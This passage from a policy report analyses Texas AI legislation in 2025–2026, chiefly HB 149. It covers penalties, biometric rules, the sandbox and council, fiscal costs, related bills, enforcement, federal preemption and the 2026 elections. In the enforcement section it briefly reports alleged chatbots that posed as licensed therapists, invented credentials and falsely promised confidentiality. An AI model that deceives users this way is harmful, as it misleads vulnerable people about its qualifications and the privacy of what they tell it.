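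Suppose the landlord lets the violation continue for 30 days after the cure period, and a court finds a single curable violation. The base penalty is $10,000 to $12,000. The daily penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 adds $60,000 to $1.2 million, for a total of $70,000 to $1,212,000. If the court finds the violation uncurable, the base penalty is $80,000 to $200,000 and the total is $140,000 to $1.4 million.

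These totals assume that the court adds the daily penalty to the base penalty and counts days from the end of the cure period. The act does not settle either point. It also does not specify whether unlawfully screening 500 tenants with software counts as one violation or 500, which could affect the totals much more.

### Biometric data

HB 149 restricts how government uses AI to identify people. It also amends an older Texas law that requires companies to inform people and get their consent before capturing their fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose.

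The committee substitute removed wording that had limited the ban on biometric identification by government to systems designed "to constrain civil liberties". It also added a definition of biometric data that excludes photographs, videos and any data generated from them. The ban separately covers images gathered from the internet or other public sources. It would therefore probably not cover a police force that compared a suspect's face with its own mugshots, but it could cover one that searched pictures collected online. The ban applies only if the person has not consented and the gathering would infringe a legal right. The Senate's definition of "governmental entity" also exempts public universities and hospital districts from this ban and the one on social scoring.

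Under the House committee's version, companies could not treat a picture's presence online as consent by itself. The Senate committee made an exception for pictures that people make public themselves. It also widened the exemptions from the older law to cover AI for security, preventing fraud, and investigating or prosecuting "any other illegal activity". That last exemption looks helpful to Clearview AI, whose representative had testified three weeks earlier. The Senate Research Center's analysis does not connect the exemption to the testimony.

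### The sandbox and the council

The House committee moved sandbox applications from the AI council to DIR. It also specified that during a test, neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish a company for breaking a rule that the program has waived, though the act's own bans still apply. The Senate committee added a second approval, from any agency that would normally regulate the company. A business testing AI that sets insurance premiums would probably need permission from the Department of Insurance as well as DIR.

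The House version gave the council ten members, eight from the public and two nonvoting legislators. The Senate committee cut it to seven public members by removing both legislators and one of the governor's four appointees. The governor now appoints three members, and the lieutenant governor and the speaker appoint two each. With seven voting members instead of eight, the council is less likely to tie.

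The Senate also reduced the council's role. In the House version, the council would "investigate and evaluate" undue influence by technology companies and monitor the sandbox with DIR. In the Senate version, it only evaluates that influence and receives DIR's reports on the sandbox. The Senate did let the council recommend a company's removal from the sandbox based on its own findings, whereas the House version required a regulatory agency to make the finding first.

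### Requests and outcomes

The table compares what groups asked for with the enrolled version. A match does not prove that the request caused the change.

| Group | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Prosperity | Stop the bill, mainly because of the political viewpoint clause | Clause replaced on the House floor; bill passed |
| NetChoice | Make clear what counts as intent | No definition, but protection when others misuse a system |
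| Texas e-Health Alliance | Allow for emergencies and personal representatives in health disclosures | Met by the Senate committee |
| Texas e-Health Alliance | Define "government agency" | Partly met on the Senate floor, using a different term |
| Texas e-Health Alliance | Reconsider quarterly sandbox reports | Not met |
| Texas Appleseed | Let the council examine companies in the sandbox | Not met, though the council can recommend removal |
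| Texas Civil Justice League | Have an agency write rules and handle violations | Not met |

Business and health groups got more of what they wanted than the one consumer group in the table, but not all of it. The preemption of local AI rules, which had worried some members of the House committee, remained in the bill through every rewrite.

### The cost and the governor's signature

The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025) put the cost of the bill at $24.9 million through August 2027. The attorney general's office expected to spend $4 million a year on outside experts for investigations and lawsuits, and about $4.1 million initially on technology, including the complaint system. DIR expected technology costs of $3 million a year, mostly for cloud computing in the sandbox. The board could not estimate how much the state would collect in penalties.

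The bill provided no money. Schwertner's remaining floor amendment excused state agencies from any duty to act under the bill in a fiscal year for which the legislature had not specifically funded that duty. An agency that relies on this must report it in its next budget request and estimate the cost of complying. The provision could delay the sandbox or the complaint system. A state agency without specific funding could also claim that it does not have to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, even though telling them would cost very little. The bans on harmful uses apply regardless of funding, because the provision covers only duties to act.

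Abbott's main concern was federal money. In his *Message* (Texas Office of the Governor, 2025), he noted that a budget bill pending in Congress would bar states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, and that states that disobeyed could lose substantial federal funds. He signed HB 149 because it was "unclear what federal law may ultimately say". If Congress did prohibit enforcement, state agencies were to do whatever was necessary to protect their federal funding. Congress dropped the enforcement ban before passing the bill in early July.

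## The committee's other AI bills and its work in 2026

The committee received at least eight AI bills in 2025 besides HB 149 and HB 1709, and four of them became law. Three concern the government's own use of AI, and the fourth targets financial fraud. The bills about businesses disclosing AI or training it on biometric data all failed. The table gives the outcomes listed in BillTrack50's *Texas House Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee*.

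| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HB 2818 | An AI division within DIR | Became law |
| HB 3512 | AI training for state and local government staff | Became law |
| SB 1964 | Government use of AI, with oversight by DIR | Became law |
| SB 2373 | Financial abuse using AI-generated media or phishing | Became law |
| HB 3755 | Commercial use of biometric identifiers to train AI | Died |
| HB 3808 | An AI advisory council and learning laboratory | Died |
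| HB 5496 | Disclosure and use of AI | Died |
| SB 668 | Disclosure of AI use | Died |

According to Treon's *Texas DOGE Committee Considers Numerous IT Bills*, Capriglione wrote the first four AI bills that the committee received: HB 149, HB 1709, HB 2818 and HB 3512. All but HB 1709 became law.

### HB 2818 and old computer systems

HB 2818 created a division within DIR to help agencies use generative AI, which can write text or computer code, in technology projects. Its main purpose is to modernize or replace "legacy" systems, outdated software and hardware that agencies still depend on. According to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis, C.S.H.B. 2818*, Capriglione told the committee that DIR normally hires contractors for this work and that the cost sometimes exceeds an agency's budget, partly because the projects need so many people.

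The division can do the work with AI that DIR has developed or bought, or it can hire a vendor. A vendor's AI must complete a majority of the work. Capriglione's original text set the threshold at 90 percent, and the committee substitute sensibly lowered it. People have to test converted software before an agency can rely on it to pay benefits or issue licenses, and a 90 percent rule would have left vendors little room for that testing.

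Even the lower threshold will be hard to apply, because the enrolled version of the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2818* (2025) does not specify how to measure the work. Suppose a vendor's AI translates an old program into a modern language in a day, and engineers then spend two months testing the result. The AI has done most of the work if it is measured in lines of code, but very little if it is measured in hours.

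Nobody opposed the bill at its hearing on 26 March 2025, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2025). Renzo Soto of TechNet testified for it, though he was neutral on HB 149 the same day. TechNet's members could win state contracts under HB 2818 but could face fines under HB 149. Texas 2036, a public policy group, registered its support without testifying, and three DIR officials were neutral. After the session, Texas 2036's *Strengthening Texas' Digital Infrastructure* listed HB 2818 under "Responsible AI Use in Government" and argued that modern technology would help the state serve and protect Texans. The bill is more about efficiency than responsibility, since it doesn't require the division to check the AI's work for errors or bias.

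The main objections came from Texas Policy Research, which favors limited government. In *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI*, written before the Senate took up the bill, the group put the cost at $8.1 million through 2027, with $5 million in recurring costs each year and nine new employees. It wanted performance benchmarks, a budget cap and a sunset review, in which the legislature would have to decide whether to continue the division. It also feared that state-run AI would crowd out private companies. That fear looks exaggerated, because the division can hire private vendors and the trade group for many of the companies at risk supported the bill.

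The group's complaint that HB 2818 had "zero built-in accountability" is also overstated. The division must write a cost analysis of every finished project, comparing the time, money and resources the project used with what traditional methods would have required. But the division will judge its own projects against its own estimate of the alternative, and the bill does not require it to send the analysis to anyone. The request for benchmarks was reasonable, but the enrolled version has none.

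The House passed HB 2818 on 25 April 2025 by 111 votes to 14, and the Senate passed it on 26 May by 30 to 1. The House accepted the Senate's changes on 28 May by 105 to 32, with more members opposed than in April. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, four months before HB 149.

### Training and oversight for agencies

HB 3512 provides for training certain employees and officials of state agencies and local governments in AI. Texas 2036 argued that training would help them manage the risks of new technology, benefit more from AI and use it ethically and securely. The training also complements HB 2818, because agency staff will have to judge whether software built largely by AI works.

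The committee heard HB 3512 on 2 April 2025. Later in the same meeting, members took testimony on the general subject of "Government Use and Regulation of AI and Emerging Technology". The minutes record the topic but not what the witnesses said. The testimony cannot have influenced the committee's version of HB 149, because members had already approved that version that afternoon.

SB 1964, by Senator Tan Parker, a Republican from Flower Mound, covers AI systems and data management in government. The version awaiting a Senate vote would require agencies to inventory their AI tools and follow a code of ethics, according to Texas Policy Research. Vendors that broke the ethical or disclosure rules could lose their contracts, and DIR would run new training, sandbox and advisory programs. The Senate passed the bill on 28 April, according to LegiPlex, and it reached the committee two days later.

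HB 149 forbids government to use AI in certain ways, such as social scoring, but does not address DIR's need to know which AI systems agencies have. An inventory would give DIR that information, without which it can hardly supervise those systems.

Texas Policy Research estimated that SB 1964 would cost $7.28 million in its first two years and more than $4 million a year through 2030, and add ten state employees. It objected to giving an unelected agency broad power to make rules, and warned that vague ethical duties could discourage vendors. The last point is a good one, because a company that can lose a contract for breaching a code needs to know what the code requires before it bids.

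The group also criticized the Senate for dropping a public complaint portal and mandatory impact assessments from the original bill, saying this left people harmed by AI decisions with too little redress. This criticism is hard to reconcile with its other objections, because both features would probably have required more state employees and the assessments would have meant more paperwork.

The estimates for HB 149, HB 2818 and SB 1964 totaled about $40 million for the first two years and 39 new employees. Texas Policy Research saw a trend toward regulating AI "from the top down" through new councils, divisions and ethics codes. The enrolled version of HB 2818 limits duplication somewhat by requiring DIR to coordinate the new division with its work under any other AI law, including by sharing information and personnel.

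### The bills on private business

The broadest of the failed bills was HB 5496, by Bhojani, the committee's vice chair. According to Texas Policy Research's *HB 5496*, it would have required AI detection tools and explanations of decisions based on AI, and banned discrimination by AI. It would have been enforced under the state's deceptive trade practices law. Bhojani filed the bill on 14 March 2025, the same day Capriglione filed HB 149. Less than three weeks later, Bhojani offered the committee substitute that removed consumers' right to an explanation from HB 149. Offering the substitute may have been a formality, since Capriglione was both the committee's chair and the bill's author.

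Senator Hughes's SB 668 got further. Treon summarized it as requiring disclosure when AI makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce approved it 10–0 on 9 April, according to the Texas Legislature's *Texas Senate Bill SB668* (2025), and the full Senate passed it. It reached Capriglione's committee on 28 April and died in the House. SB 1964 reached the committee two days later and became law, so a shortage of time does not fully explain why SB 668 failed.

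HB 3808 would have created an AI advisory council and a laboratory for experiments with AI. Its failure probably mattered less, because HB 149 already provided for a council and a sandbox. HB 3755, which dealt with companies that use biometric identifiers to train AI, also failed, though HB 149 made its own changes to the state's biometric privacy law.

Two of the AI bills that passed apply to private parties. HB 149 bans harmful uses of AI, and SB 2373 creates a civil penalty and a criminal offense for financial exploitation using AI-generated media or phishing messages. Both mainly address misconduct, and neither requires most businesses to tell customers that they use AI.

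The legislature was therefore much more willing to place routine duties on state agencies than on companies. One likely reason is that the state pays for its agencies' compliance, so no industry has much reason to oppose such bills. But the Senate's support for SB 668 shows that a disclosure rule for the private sector had some chance of passing.

### The committee between sessions

Texas House committees work between regular sessions on subjects that the speaker assigns, known as interim charges. Burrows gave the committee four in March 2026, according to the Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Committee Charges* (2026). One was to study how the state could use technology, including AI, to detect fraud, waste and abuse. Another was to examine whether the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act adequately protects residents and businesses. A third was to oversee the three agencies in the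 committee's jurisdiction.

The remaining charge was to monitor all the laws that had come through the committee in 2025, including HB 150, which established the Texas Cyber Command; HB 3963, on an integrated data system for early childhood; and SB 14, on how agencies adopt rules. The charge did not name HB 149 but also covered it.

The committee then scheduled a hearing on the charges for 19 August 2026, with Capriglione still in the chair. The Texas House of Representatives' *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026) was narrower than Burrows's instructions, limiting the monitoring item to "the following legislation" and listing only the same three laws. HB 149 was not among the eight topics open to online public comment. Members could still have asked about the law's sandbox and council under the heading of DIR, but the agenda suggests that the committee did not consider its best-known AI law a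 priority for review, perhaps because the law was less than eight months old.

Texas Policy Research Action sent written testimony on three of the topics. On SB 14, its representative, Jeramy Kitchen (2026), praised the new Texas Regulatory Efficiency Office for launching an AI-powered search of state regulations and a portal where people can report outdated rules. The office's first round of reviews had identified more than 435 regulations at 11 agencies for amendment or repeal, with estimated savings of $123 million. Kitchen noted that these were still recommendations and asked the committee to track how many the agencies carried out.

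### HB 149 in force

Texans can now use the privacy form on the attorney general's website to complain about AI systems, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*. The form also covers data breaches and the misuse of personal information. It is an awkward fit for some complaints under HB 149, because a tenant who suspects that screening software discriminated may not think of it as a privacy problem. The state's Government Code separately requires the attorney general to work with DIR on a web page for AI complaints, as Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026) shows.

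Attorney General Ken Paxton had started investigating AI companies before HB 149 took effect. On 18 August 2025 he announced an investigation of two developers whose chatbots allegedly posed as licensed mental health professionals, made up credentials and promised confidentiality while logging what users told them. Hudson Cook's *Texas AG opens investigation into AI developers for allegedly misleading children* reports that Paxton demanded information from both companies under consumer protection law. The investigation suggests that the House committee did little to weaken HB 149 when it removed the bill's ban on deceptive practices.

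The attorney general may also still find the older Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act more attractive than HB 149. In February 2026, Bracewell and Syed (2026) described in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* how Paxton was increasingly using the act against technology companies, including Roblox, TikTok and Sony, which they attributed to its breadth and flexibility. HB 149 is less convenient for the state because of its intent requirements and cure period. It would be more useful where nobody has been deceived, for example against a company that deliberately designed software to discriminate.

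### Federal preemption

In July 2025 Congress dropped its proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but a narrower version returned in June 2026, when two members of the US House, one from each party, released a draft bill. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

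This would threaten HB 149 less than the 2025 proposal did. Many of HB 149's bans apply to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system for a forbidden purpose. Under wording like the draft's, a company could argue that Texas may not enforce the bans on development, but the bans on deployment would be more likely to survive. The laws on agencies' own use of AI would probably be safe, because they regulate how the state runs its offices. The three-year period could still matter in Texas because it might cover two regular legislative sessions.

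### The 2026 election and the next session

The election of 3 November 2026 changed who will carry out HB 149. Gina Hinojosa, a Democratic state representative from Austin, defeated Abbott with 56 percent of the vote (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). Democrats had last won the governorship in 1990. As governor, Hinojosa will fill three of the AI council's seven seats as they come open, and can decide whether to keep Abbott's instruction to agencies about protecting federal funding.

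The attorney general's race matters more for companies because HB 149 leaves nearly all enforcement to the attorney general. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset* that Johnson, also a Democrat, beat Mayes Middleton. How often Texas applies the law will depend largely on Johnson.

Cobler (2026) reports in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature* that Democrats will take control of the House in January 2027, while Republicans keep the Senate. The House adopts new rules at the start of each session, so the committee will continue only if the new majority wants it. If the committee continues and the House again reserves chairs for the majority party, a Democrat will lead it. Capriglione is unlikely to be a member, because Klibanoff and Downey (2025) reported in The Texas Tribune in July 2025 that he would not seek re-election.

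Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day of filing for the 2027 session (Ardary, 2026, *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session*). One early AI bill, Representative Suleman Lalani's HB 914, would extend to businesses the disclosure duty that HB 149 placed on government agencies. A company that makes an AI system available to consumers would have to tell them, before or at the start of the interaction, that they are talking to AI (600 ESPN El Paso, *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI*). If HB 914 passes as filed, it will take effect on 1 September 2027.

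HB 914 revives HB 1709's proposal to require some businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI. The Senate passed SB 668 in 2025, but the House, then under Republican control, let it die, so a Republican Senate may be less of an obstacle than it seems.
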